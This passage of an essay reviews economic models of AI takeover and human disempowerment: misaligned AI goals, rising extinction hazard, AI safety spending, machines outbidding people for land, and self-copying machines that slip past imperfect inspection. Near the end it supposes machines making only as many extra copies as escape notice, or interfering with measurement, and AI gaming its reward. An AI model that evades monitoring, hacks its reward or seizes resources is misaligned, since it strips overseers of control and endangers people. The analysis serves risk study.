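In the simplest failure, the AI's goal has nothing to do with people. Growiec and Prettner use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that puts all energy and materials into making paperclips, so people die for lack of both. In the model they die at time zero, though a real AI might need people for some years to run mines and power stations.

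Another failure occurs when the AI's goal covers only part of human consumption. Suppose people need two kinds of goods, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and the goal includes only $C_1$. Supplying $C_2$ uses resources and does not advance the AI's goal, so it supplies as little as possible. If $C_2$ is fresh water or breathable air, everyone dies. This may happen late, because the AI may first have to invent a way to produce $C_1$ without $C_2$. The example works only if the AI counts all goods delivered, because an AI that counted only goods used by living people would have a reason to keep them alive.

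The goal can also be too broad. If the AI counts something lethal as consumption, it will supply that too. Growiec and Prettner give the examples of a new drug that causes bliss and addiction, and bacteria that turn plant matter into energy but kill people. Nobody could have ruled out the drug, since it did not exist when the AI's goals became fixed.

A different danger comes from side effects that build up as the economy grows. These include pollution and climate change, the risk of nuclear war or an engineered disease, and damage to people's minds from living in a world where nothing depends on them. No single decision is fatal, but the chance of extinction rises each year, and an AI that settled its goals before anyone understood the danger may do nothing about it.

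Finally, the AI may stop working. It might find a way to give itself unlimited reward without doing anything, or it might expect the future to be bad by its own standards and switch itself off. By then people would not understand the machines that feed them. They would have to rebuild an economy from their own labour, perhaps while fighting one another. This is the only failure that need not end in doom, because Growiec and Prettner leave open whether humanity would survive it.

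These describe how things could go wrong, but the model does not derive them from anything more basic. They are useful because they show that people could die out long after a takeover that seemed to have gone well.

### Why growth does not reveal the outcome

In the good outcome, the AI solves this problem:

$$\max_{C} \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(C)\,dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot K = Y - C - \delta K.$$

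The paperclip AI solves this one:

$$\max_{C^\dagger} \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(C^\dagger)\,dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot K = Y - C^\dagger - \delta K.$$

The two problems differ only in the good being consumed: $C$ is what people consume, and $C^\dagger$ is some other good, such as paperclips. If the two economies start with the same machines and have the same $\rho$, $\delta$ and $u$, replacing $C$ with $C^\dagger$ turns the solution of the first problem into the solution of the second. Capital, output, investment and growth are therefore the same at every date.

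A numerical illustration, which is not in the paper, may help. Let each unit of capital produce 0.35 units of output a year, so that $Y = 0.35K$, with depreciation of 5%, a discount rate of 3% and risk aversion $\theta$ of 1.5. The best growth rate is

$$g = \frac{0.35 - 0.05 - 0.03}{1.5} = 18\%.$$

With 100 units of capital, output is 35. The AI invests 23 of these, 5 to replace worn-out machines and 18 to add new ones, and the remaining 12 (34% of output) go to consumption. These figures are the same in both economies, but people get all 12 units in one and are dead in the other. An economist who saw only total output, investment and growth could not tell the two apart. A more patient AI would grow its economy faster (20% a year if it did not discount at all), so the economist could learn something about technology and patience from the growth rate, but nothing about who benefits.

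In one intermediate case, people receive all the consumption at first, but their share shrinks at a steady rate while the economy grows at 18%.

| Human share of consumption | Share after 50 years | Human consumption after 50 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| stays at 100% | 100% | 8,100 |
| shrinks by 10% a year | 0.7% | 55 |
| shrinks by 20% a year | 0.005% | 0.37 |
| zero from the start | 0% | 0 |

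The second row shows relative disempowerment, in which people become 55 times richer but own almost none of the total wealth. In the third row, people grow steadily poorer and eventually lose the means to live. The growth rate is 18% in every row.

The table suggests that the economy could accelerate and people could still vanish. If so, *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) starts from too simple a premise, that human civilisation will either strongly accelerate its growth or vanish.

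The same equations can support a more hopeful argument. Suppose the AI mostly wants paperclips but gives human consumption a small weight $w$ in its objective. If it values both with the same function $u$, the best split gives people $w^{1/\theta}$ units for every unit of paperclips. With a weight of 0.3%, that is about 2%. If people today consume 50 times the minimum they need to live, 2% would just keep them alive, and at 18% growth they would be back at today's level after 22 years. So an AI that cared even slightly about people would avoid the first failure, provided that it wanted for them something close to what they want for themselves. The model doesn't indicate how likely such an AI is.

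### How much risk a planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner measure consumption $C$ in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and satisfaction by

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\theta} - 1}{1-\theta}.$$

The parameter $\theta$, called risk aversion, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At the preferred value of 1.5, the formula becomes $u = 2(1 - 1/\sqrt{C})$, so satisfaction is zero at the survival minimum and stays below 2 however rich people become. When $\theta$ is 1, satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption and has no ceiling. Extinction scores zero in both cases.

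The planner then compares total discounted satisfaction in two worlds, one that grows at 1.75% in safety and one that grows at 30% and may end. With 3% discounting and risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept

- certain extinction, if it came no earlier than 196 years after the takeover;
- a risk of immediate extinction of at most 0.28%;
- a 1.2% risk of extinction after 50 years, if there were also a 0.003% risk at the start.

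(The paper's text at one point gives the second figure as 0.0028%, which is a misprint, since the table lists a probability of 0.0028 and the later discussion gives 0.28%.) The tolerated risk is higher for a delayed extinction because discounting at 3% for 50 years reduces the weight of everything after that date to 22%.

With logarithmic satisfaction, the planner would accept extinction after 42 years, or a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With risk aversion of 2, the planner would accept only about a one in 90,000 chance. Growiec's seminar slides of February 2026 used 2 as the main case, while the paper revised in April uses 1.5. That change alone makes the headline figure for acceptable risk more than 200 times larger, although economists regard both values as reasonable.

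The comparison also leaves out a third scenario in the tree, where people keep control of transformative AI and growth rises moderately. Instead, it assumes that growth without a takeover stays at its historical rate. If human-controlled AI could deliver 5% growth, the planner would accept a takeover risk of only about 0.17%, because there would be less to gain from taking the risk.

### The starting level of consumption

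These results depend heavily on the starting level of consumption, which Growiec and Prettner do not report. They say they use today's level, and working backwards from their tables gives about 47,000 times the survival minimum. That figure looks like yearly consumption per person in dollars. If so, the model assumes a person can survive on one dollar a year.

This matters because satisfaction has a ceiling. If people today consume 47,000 times the minimum, they already have 99.5% of the maximum satisfaction, so a planner would risk little to gain the remaining 0.5%. If they consume 50 times the minimum, which would put the minimum at about $2.60 a day, they have 86% of the maximum. The planner would then accept about an 8.8% risk of immediate extinction, instead of 0.28%.

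Growiec and Prettner vary growth, discounting and risk aversion over wide ranges but keep the starting level fixed. They posted replication files in May 2026, which should make it easy to rerun the tables with other values.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones bases the same quantity on what Americans typically pay to reduce their risk of death. These payments imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, a starting level of 47,000 makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, which is $17 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year. The next table shows how their results change with the starting level, at 3% discounting, 30% growth and risk aversion of 1.5. Only the first row's results appear in their paper.

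| Starting consumption (minimum = 1) | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerated immediate risk | Earliest tolerated date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 430 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 50 | 12 | 8.8% | 82 years |
| 16 | 6 | 16% | 63 years |

The last row uses Jones's value of life, and the planner then accepts a 16% chance of killing everybody. The near-total caution that Growiec and Prettner find is therefore not a robust result of their model. Many people will think a planner who accepts that risk is reckless, and they may take this as a reason to distrust the method.

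### Jones's one-off gamble

In Jones's simplest model, a planner decides how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending the world. Another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. A year of life is worth six today, and its value rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the value reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three total risk of ending the world. With risk aversion of 2, it reaches ten after consumption has grown by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% total risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never switch the AI on in either case. Jones admits that both risk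 figures are made up.

In a richer version of the model, society takes the whole risk on the day it adopts the AI, and growth then rises from 2% to 10%. The highest acceptable risk is 35% if satisfaction rises nearly logarithmically with consumption, 4.9% if risk aversion is 2, and 1.9% if it is 3. With risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7% risk. Growiec and Prettner's formula gives about 8% for the same risk aversion if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so the two models give similar results when life is valued the same way in both.

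Health gains change the acceptable risk more than wealth gains do. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Growiec and Prettner mention that AI might cure diseases or prevent wars, but their main calculations count only consumption, so they may underrate what a takeover by an aligned AI could offer.

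In Jones's richer model, however, everybody who survives the first day is safe from AI for good, so the model leaves out what an AI does with its power over the following centuries. Growiec and Prettner's main addition is to let the danger arrive later.

### What safety is worth

The two papers on risk also lead to estimates of how much society should spend on making AI safe. For these estimates, Growiec and Prettner assume logarithmic satisfaction, which makes people readier to gamble. Their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This share is less sensitive to the starting level than the tolerated risks are. Starting from 50 times the minimum instead of 47,000 times lowers it only to 75%.

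Growiec and Prettner claim that even the estimates of a sceptic like LeCun would justify spending at least 10% of consumption a year. Their calculation assumes a 1% chance of misalignment and a 1% chance of non-corrigibility once AI has taken over, or about 2% in total. But this treats the risk after a takeover as the overall risk. In their tree, LeCun also thinks a takeover is very unlikely, and his overall p(doom) is about 0.01%. By the same formula, an immediate risk of that size would justify about 0.2% of consumption, which is still around $40 billion a year for the United States. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, so their conclusion that society spends far too little still holds.

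Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from smaller numbers. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

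All this spending has to happen before a takeover, because afterwards the AI, rather than people, would decide whether to pay for safety.

### Risk that rises with wealth

For the failure where side effects build up, Growiec and Prettner let the extinction hazard $m$ rise with the logarithm of consumption:

$$m(t) = \varepsilon \log C(t).$$

When consumption grows at a constant rate $g$, the hazard rises by the same amount every year and never stops rising. Extinction is then certain in the end. If consumption starts at the survival minimum, humanity's expected remaining lifespan is

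$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\varepsilon g}}.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, humanity lasts 72 years with growth of 30% a year and 177 years with growth of 5%. Growing six times as fast cuts the lifespan by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six. At the starting level implied by the paper's other results, the hazard is already about 1% a year on the day of the takeover, and humanity lasts about 47 years with 30% growth and 72 years with 5%.

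In Growiec and Prettner's table, a planner with risk aversion of 1.5 refuses a risk of this kind unless $\varepsilon$ is extremely close to zero, although they also report that the planner would never accept one. By a rough calculation, the limit is about 0.000004. They also try a hazard that levels off, in which case the planner accepts a long-run maximum of about 0.009% a year, or slightly under 1% a century.

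But nobody knows what $\varepsilon$ is. If it were a billionth, humanity would last about 72,000 years at 30% growth, starting from the survival minimum. Growiec and Prettner nevertheless write that transformative AI without a guarantee of alignment and corrigibility would probably cut humanity's expected lifespan to "mere decades". Their own probability tree does not support this unless the good outcome is almost impossible. They put humanity's lifespan under natural risks alone at a few hundred thousand years or more. With all four probabilities at 0.5, a takeover goes well one time in four, and a quarter of 300,000 years is 75,000. They estimate that nuclear and biological weapons would shorten this by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves centuries at least. Such an average can be long even if immediate extinction is very likely.

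The hazard rises without limit because the AI never spends anything on reducing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study economies where a planner can buy safety. Growiec and Prettner give the hazard in that model as

$$m(t) = \tilde m\, C(t)^{\varepsilon} x(t)^{\beta},$$

where $x$ is the fraction of output that people consume, and the rest goes to reducing risk. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, for example, doubling consumption doubles the hazard, while halving $x$ at a given level of consumption cuts it to a quarter. Humanity can last for ever only if $x$ falls towards zero fast enough. This sounds like a grim bargain, but in a fast-growing economy people can consume a shrinking fraction of output and still become richer.

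Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a richer society is willing to give up more for safety, so the hazard may first rise with wealth and then fall. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that inequality or pollution rises and then falls as a country develops. Faster growth brings the safer period forward and shortens the time spent with each dangerous technology. Stopping growth is also unsafe if a dangerous technology already exists. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high.

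The two models reach different conclusions about growth because they make different assumptions about who decides how much to spend on safety. An aligned and corrigible AI would notice the danger and spend resources to reduce it, as Growiec and Prettner expect. An AI with other goals would presumably spend resources to avoid dangers to itself. This might protect people from nuclear war, which could destroy the machines' power stations and factories, but not from a virus that infects only humans. So unless the machines value people, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism applies under AI rule only to the risks that people and machines share.

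### What the welfare measure leaves out

Growiec and Prettner's formula scores extinction as zero, so how much worse extinction is than ordinary life depends on how far above zero ordinary life scores, which the survival minimum determines. They also keep consumption at or above that minimum throughout, so no living person ever scores below zero. In the model, a future in which people survive in misery can therefore never be worse than extinction, which excludes the outcomes most feared by anyone who believes that some lives are worse than no life.

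The formula does not include how much influence people have. A population that governs itself gets the same score as one that lives as well-fed pets if both consume the same amount. Growiec and Prettner list the loss of agency among the side effects that might endanger people, but only as a possible cause of catastrophe. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would accept less risk of a takeover than their planner does, and might refuse even a takeover that was certain to go well.

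The formula also counts only human welfare. If machines could enjoy what they consumed, and their enjoyment counted as much as ours, the two maximisation problems above would describe equally good worlds. Most people would reject this, and Growiec and Prettner do so by assumption, without arguing for it.

People who agreed on what to count might still disagree on how cautious to be. People accept risks to their own lives more readily than an equal risk to everyone, perhaps because humanity can recover from individual deaths but not from extinction. Jones's planner instead treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Growiec and Prettner also point out that the decision to deploy transformative AI will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of companies, who seem unusually willing to take risks. The benevolent planner in both models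 provides a standard for judging such people but doesn't describe how they will behave.

### A single AI in charge

Growiec and Prettner model a single AI with one goal. They defend this by pointing out that software costs nothing to copy and can run on all available hardware at once, whereas a person's intelligence is confined to one brain. An AI slightly better than its rivals could use its lead to gain more computing power and improve itself further, until it dominated the rest. This is plausible if improvement is fast and nobody can copy the leader. If several systems stayed roughly equal, each would have to consider what the others might do, and the outcome would no longer follow from any one system's goal. Growiec and Prettner think people would fare badly in that case too, but they do not model it.

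## Models in which machines compete for resources

Growiec and Prettner model an economy with a single AI in charge. If many AI systems held power at once, each would need energy, hardware and space for it, and people would need some of the same resources. A few economists have studied this case by dropping the assumption that machines are only property.

### People and machines on the same footing

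Economics textbooks treat people as agents who consume, work and have preferences, and machines as objects that people invest in. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, the economist Anton Korinek (2018) describes both in the same terms. People absorb food and housing, and machines absorb electricity and silicon. Both supply labour, and both multiply at a rate that depends on how much they absorb.

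Output depends on human labour $L_h$, machine labour $L_m$, their productivities $A_h$ and $A_m$, and a factor $T$ that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy:

$$Y = F(A_h L_h,\; A_m L_m,\; T).$$

Machines absorb whatever people don't, so $X_h + X_m = Y$. Each kind also has a subsistence level, the amount per head that keeps its population constant. Korinek's frontier consists of the largest human and machine populations that the economy can sustain together, and moving along it to have more machines means having fewer people.

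In his simplest case, machines can replace people completely:

$$Y = T^{\alpha}(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^{1-\alpha}.$$

If machines produce little relative to their upkeep, the economy supports the most people when it has no machines, because each machine uses more than it adds. Above a threshold, machines add more than they use, so the same land can support more people. When $\alpha$ is one half, a machine passes the threshold if it produces more than twice as much as a person with the same upkeep.

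The table shows this for machines that do ten times as much work as a person for the same upkeep. The numbers are illustrative and not from Korinek. Without machines, the land supports 100 people.

| Who owns the land | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| people own all of it | 278 | 222 |
| people own half | 203 | 556 |
| people own a tenth | 50 | 902 |
| machines own all of it | 0 | 1,000 |

In the first row, a person's wages cover only a tenth of their upkeep, and rent from the land covers the rest. The machines earn just enough to maintain themselves. Korinek points out that one can describe the machines either as owned by people or as free but without wealth.

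The last row describes an economy with no people in it. Machines can produce for other machines, so Korinek calls the common belief that an economy needs human customers a fallacy. After a takeover, machines would therefore not need to keep people alive as customers.

Korinek also asks what happens as machines become ever more productive. He concludes that human wages and human numbers fall towards zero unless

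1. people keep all the rent from the fixed factor,
2. machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that people need, or
3. machines depend on some good that only human labour can make.

Full automation rules out the third exception by definition. The slides state this "Iron Law of Population" without proof, and it seems to assume that machines gradually acquire the land. In the example, people who keep a tenth of the land benefit from better machines. If each machine did the work of 100 people instead of ten, that land would support about 480 people instead of 50. People in this model are in danger if they lose the land, and more productive machines threaten them mainly because the machines can outbid them for it.

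### What happened to horses

In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), Korinek illustrates the framework with horses. People and horses depended on each other for centuries, until the tractor made horses useless on farms. The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that human labour would lose its importance in the same way.

The essay *Learning more from horse employment history* makes a good case for taking the comparison between human workers and horses seriously, though most economists dismiss it. Horses survived several technologies that people expected to replace them. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, yet canals did not reduce the overall demand for horses, because people shipped far more goods. Railways did destroy the long-distance coach trade. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from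 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to reach the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Motor vehicles were different because they eventually did nearly everything a horse could do. Around 1915, tractor sellers were still reassuring farmers that some light jobs would always need a horse. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

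Economists who expect human work to survive often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a producer that is worse at everything should still specialise in what it does least badly. The essay shows why this did not keep horses in work. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, since each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse, the farmer does better without it. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as horses disappeared, and cheaper hay slowed their decline but did not stop it.

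People differ from horses in ways that might matter. *What about the horses* raises the objection that people can use technology and capital, so better technology makes their work more valuable. One reply to the essay is that this holds only until machines outperform people at everything. After that, the money spent on equipping a person would buy more output if spent on another AI. Another difference, that people can own property, seems more important for the period after a takeover. If horses had held secure title to their pasture, they would have survived the tractor, though they would have needed someone to enforce that title.

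Many farmers also kept their old horses out of affection after buying a tractor. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, only 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. This affection mostly allowed horses to live out their lives, but did little to maintain the number of horses.

### Who gets the resources

Korinek's frontier shows which populations are possible, but which of them occurs depends on who controls the resources. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), he lists several ways machines could gain control of them. Where the law lets machines own property, they may start with some wealth or accumulate it by being more productive or more patient than people. They may also gain resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. Computer viruses, for example, already take computing power without the owners' permission.

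The framework does not specify how strong each of these would be. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, similarly divide a fixed stock of resources between people and AI, and assume that the AI share is 5%. Their model can calculate total output, but not how resources would be divided, which matters most to people.

A small example shows how much could happen under ordinary property law. Suppose machines start with 1% of all wealth and increase it by 30% a year, while people increase theirs by 25%, both compounded continuously. The ratio of human to machine wealth starts at 99 and shrinks with the difference between the two rates, so people own half of all wealth when

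$$99\,e^{-0.05t} = 1, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 99}{0.05} \approx 92 \text{ years}.$$

People grow richer throughout, with nearly ten billion times their original wealth by year 92, but after 200 years they own less than half a percent of the total. The gap in growth rates could come entirely from people spending more of their returns, as with Trammell and Patel's savers. The timing depends only on the size of the gap. If it were one percentage point instead of five, people would still own half after 460 years.

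Machines can build more robots and computers but not more land, and land goes to whoever pays most. People with half a percent of all wealth could afford roughly half a percent of the land, however many manufactured goods they had. They can therefore have more and more of everything machines make and still become unable to afford farmland. Relative disempowerment becomes absolute if people have to bid against machines for something they need that is in fixed supply.

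### A Malthusian race

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until food runs short, so most people stay near subsistence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz think the Industrial Revolution let rich countries escape this because production grew faster than population. They warn that the escape may not last if people have to share the world with machines that multiply faster.

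Over time, machines produce more from the same inputs and become cheaper to make. Computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two years, while the amount of food and housing needed to raise a child has changed much less. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that machines will outcompete people for resources in the long run unless someone intervenes.

At first, people would gain from trading with machines, which would mostly need things that people have little use for, such as silicon. Later the machines would multiply until they competed with people for land and energy, and prices would rise beyond what most people could pay. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that the population might then shrink over generations as people decided they could not afford enough children, but they do not expect mass starvation. Such a decline is plausible, but fertility has also fallen in countries where incomes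 were rising, so a shrinking population would be weak evidence that machines were crowding people out.

The limit on resources could also rise. Humanity uses only about 0.1% of the energy that the Earth receives from the sun, as Korinek and Stiglitz note, and machines might collect more in space. But if energy use grew 30% a year, in about 26 years it would equal all the solar energy that reaches the Earth. So abundant energy would delay the competition only by decades, unless machines left the Earth or stopped growing.

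Korinek proposes three policies for this race:

- **A subsistence income.** People would receive enough to live on, adjusted as prices changed. Technology might also reduce how much they need.
- **A human reservation.** People would hold restricted rights to land, energy and other fixed resources.
- **Steering progress.** Governments would influence which technologies firms develop.

Korinek and Stiglitz explain the reservation in the most detail. People own nearly all the fixed resources today, so a rise in land prices would not hurt them if they kept their land and used it. But they would be tempted to sell, because machines may be more patient than people and may earn more from each acre. The reservation would therefore have to stop people from selling to machines. Because energy is used up, it needs a different rule, which would give people a permanent right to a certain amount each year.

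A tax on the fixed resources could fund the subsistence income. In *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018), Korinek argues that when machines can replace workers, the gains eventually go to whatever remains scarce, such as land. Land and natural resources would therefore be a much larger tax base than they are today.

All three policies need someone to enforce them. Korinek and Stiglitz assume in a footnote that superintelligent machines will not abolish people's property rights. That assumption looks weak given another of their footnotes, which compares people facing much more intelligent machines to a two-year-old trying to exercise property rights over adults.

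### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) gives people a much stronger starting position. In the model, people own all the firms and electricity and can unplug any machine, but they still end up with nothing to consume.

Each firm in the model runs one machine, which lasts for one period. The firm decides how much electricity to give it, and the machine's software determines how the output is divided between new machines and consumer goods. A machine of type $h$ first makes $h$ copies of itself, software included, and then uses any remaining electricity to make goods. To keep the number of machines constant, each has to make exactly one copy.

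Suppose $H$ machines using $E$ units of electricity produce $9HE/(H+E)$ units of output, and the electricity supply is fixed at one unit. These numbers are not from the paper, but they give the same two outcomes.

| Outcome | Machines | Total output | New machines | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| efficient | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| machines make only machines | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Total output is a third higher in the economy that makes nothing for people.

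Suppose a copying error produces a few machines of type 1.1, which make 10% too many copies. If buyers can read the software, each type of machine has its own price, and the market can price type 1.1 at zero. In the efficient economy, a normal machine produces three units, enough to pay for the machine (one unit) and its electricity (two units). A type 1.1 machine with the same electricity makes 1.1 worthless copies and 1.9 units of goods, less than the two units its electricity costs, so the firm unplugs it and it leaves no copies.

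Full transparency makes this protection possible but does not guarantee it. If every type sold for the same price, a firm would break even on type 1.1, give it full power and let it spread. Ely and Szentes prove that some set of prices keeps the efficient economy stable, but they do not show that the market will reach those prices.

If buyers know nothing about the software, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. The number of type 1.1 machines then grows by 10% relative to normal machines each generation. Starting from one in a million, type 1.1 machines would equal normal machines in number after about 145 generations.

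The paper's main result concerns the case in between. Buyers see roughly how many copies a machine made, with some measurement error. Let $a$ be the largest possible error and $G(x)$ the probability that the error is at most $x$. Even if the market destroys every copy from a machine whose reading is too high to be normal, a mutant's numbers grow in each generation by a factor of at least

$$h \cdot G(1 + a - h).$$

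The first term is the mutant's advantage, and the second is its chance of passing the check. To compare them, suppose the probability of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 0.1 copies, the largest possible error.

| Excess copies | Chance of detection | Change in numbers per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |
| 10% | 50% | −45% |

The market stops machines that copy themselves much too often, but not those that do so only slightly too often. More precise measurement reduces the undetected excess but never eliminates it, so no efficient economy is stable in the model.

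The economy that makes only machines is stable. A mutant machine that makes less than one copy of itself dies out, and one programmed to make more copies has no spare output to make them with. People still own the firms and the power stations, but electricity and machines have a price of zero, so this property earns them nothing. Growth models in which humans own all the capital cannot produce this outcome, because in those models the owners also decide what the capital makes.

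### How secure that result is

The latest version of the paper seems to be from January 2024. Hadfield and Koh's survey cites the result as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which says that competitive markets are efficient under certain conditions. They add that AI could cause a similar failure on the buyers' side. If AI shoppers all misjudged what people want in the same direction, prices would stop reflecting people's wants even if the factories worked perfectly.

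Ely and Szentes claim that even the slightest lack of transparency is enough for catastrophe, but this depends on how measurement errors are distributed. They assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size, so tiny excesses almost never show up. If all errors up to 0.1 copies were equally likely, a machine making 1% too many copies would fail the check 5% of the time. If the market destroyed the copies of every machine that failed, this type of machine would shrink in number by 4% a generation. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, a good enough test with errors of that kind could keep the efficient economy stable.

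The result also doesn't set a timescale, which depends on the size of the errors and how fast the machines reproduce. In the example with the smoother errors, the most successful mutant would take about 2,800 generations to go from one in a million to being as common as normal machines. If the largest error were 0.01 copies, it would take about 276,000 generations. For robots that last five years, that means 14,000 years in the first case and 1.4 million in the second. For software that copies itself every hour, it means four months and 32 years. Precise monitoring could therefore protect people for a very long time if machines reproduced slowly.

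Ely and Szentes calculate a mutant's growth only while it is too rare to affect prices, so they don't trace the economy's path from the first successful mutant to zero consumption. In practice, people would presumably notice the decline long before consumption reached zero, and they could still unplug the machines. No single firm would gain by doing so, but a government, which the model doesn't include, could order all firms to act together.

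Self-copying is the most important assumption in the model. If firms wiped every new machine and installed software from a verified master copy, errors could not pass from one generation to the next, so natural selection could not act on them. The fixed energy supply matters much less, because doubling the electricity in the example would double the final number of machines to 16, and people would still get nothing.

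Assuming that errors are small and random probably understates the problem once machines design their own successors, because a capable system could make only as many extra copies as would escape notice, or interfere with the measurement. After a takeover, people could not order the inspections or the reinstalling, but an AI government could. It would have good reason to if it cared about human consumption or disliked wasting electricity on unwanted machines.

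### Breeding and natural selection

In Ely and Szentes's model, machines do not compete with people directly. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AI over people. In his view, the competitive pressure that leads firms and armies to hand decisions to AI will also spread systems that are good at replacing people, deceiving them and gaining power.

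*The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, objects that developers select AI systems deliberately and can choose obedient ones even in a ruthless market, just as dog breeders chose docile animals. It still agrees that superintelligent AI would be a grave danger if the AI "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the argument (Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026). They think AI that can evolve might bring about a major evolutionary transition. Only seven or eight such transitions have occurred in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026). The three scientists' examples include the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of AI agents, writes modified versions of them and tests which are better at coding. Boudry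 replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people set the tests and so still decide what counts as fit.

This reply is convincing for present systems, but it does not apply after a takeover, when people would no longer be the breeders. Ely and Szentes also show that breeding can fail before then. The firms in their model are breeders who want efficient machines, and they fail because they cannot see small differences between machines.

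### When stronger agents have no reason to trade

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that people may be unable to live by trading with machines, because that trade may never happen. In their model, people and AI agents each spend fixed fractions of their money on one another's products or on their own. The total amount of money never changes, and each agent cares about its average satisfaction over the very long run.

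With two agents, buying from the other is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the satisfaction from each dollar. Suppose a machine spends all its money on a person's products. The person would eventually hold all the money if they never bought from the machine, but only half of it on average if they spent everything on the machine's products, because the money would circulate. With half as much to spend, they would need each dollar to buy twice as much satisfaction. Both sides need to meet this condition. Even when they do, there is always another equilibrium in which neither buys from the other, because neither wants to be the only one spending.

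Cai and colleagues then consider two strong agents and two weak ones, where every buyer gets more per dollar from either strong agent than from either weak one. The strong agents therefore buy only from themselves and each other. Any money a weak agent spent with them would never come back, so a weak agent that kept buying from them would run out. As a result, the two groups do not trade with each other in any equilibrium.

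Taken literally, this describes coexistence. The weak agents go on trading with each other as they did before the strong ones arrived, and lose only the gains they might have made. They can do so because money is the only scarce thing in the model. If both groups needed the same land, the strong agents might want the weak agents' fields even if they had no use for their products. Adding Korinek's fixed factor would turn coexistence into exclusion unless the weak agents could keep their share of that factor.

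The lack of trade is also less certain than the title suggests. The model fixes satisfaction per dollar, so a weak agent can't win customers by charging less. In a real market, people running out of money would cut their prices until somebody bought from them, and the AI agents in the experiments surveyed by Hadfield and Koh do adjust their prices. But a machine, like the owner of the horse, might not pay enough to cover a person's upkeep. The model's agents also can't buy something once and then stop, although a single purchase of a cure for cancer could be worth a great deal to people. And if people owned shares in the strong agents, some of the money they spent would come back to them as dividends.

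### Which assumption drives each result

| Model | Result for people | What produces it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek | numbers fall towards zero | machines acquire the land | people keep a fixed share |
| The wealth example | richer, with a vanishing share | machines' wealth always grows faster | a yearly tax on machine wealth equal to the gap |
| Ely and Szentes | own everything, consume nothing | machines copy software that buyers can't fully check | installing verified software |
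| Cai and colleagues | no trade with machines | fixed prices | people can charge less |

All four leave out a machine that gives resources to people because it values their welfare. If one such machine had sole control, it could keep doing so indefinitely. Competition makes this generosity harder to sustain. Suppose that after a takeover, 99% of machine wealth belongs to systems that earn 30% a year and spend five percentage points of that return on people, while the other 1% belongs to systems that also earn 30% but spend nothing on people. By the same arithmetic as before, the selfish systems own half of all machine wealth after 92 years. The generous systems could prevent this only by taxing or restraining the selfish ones while the generous systems still held most of the wealth.

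## What past transfers of power show

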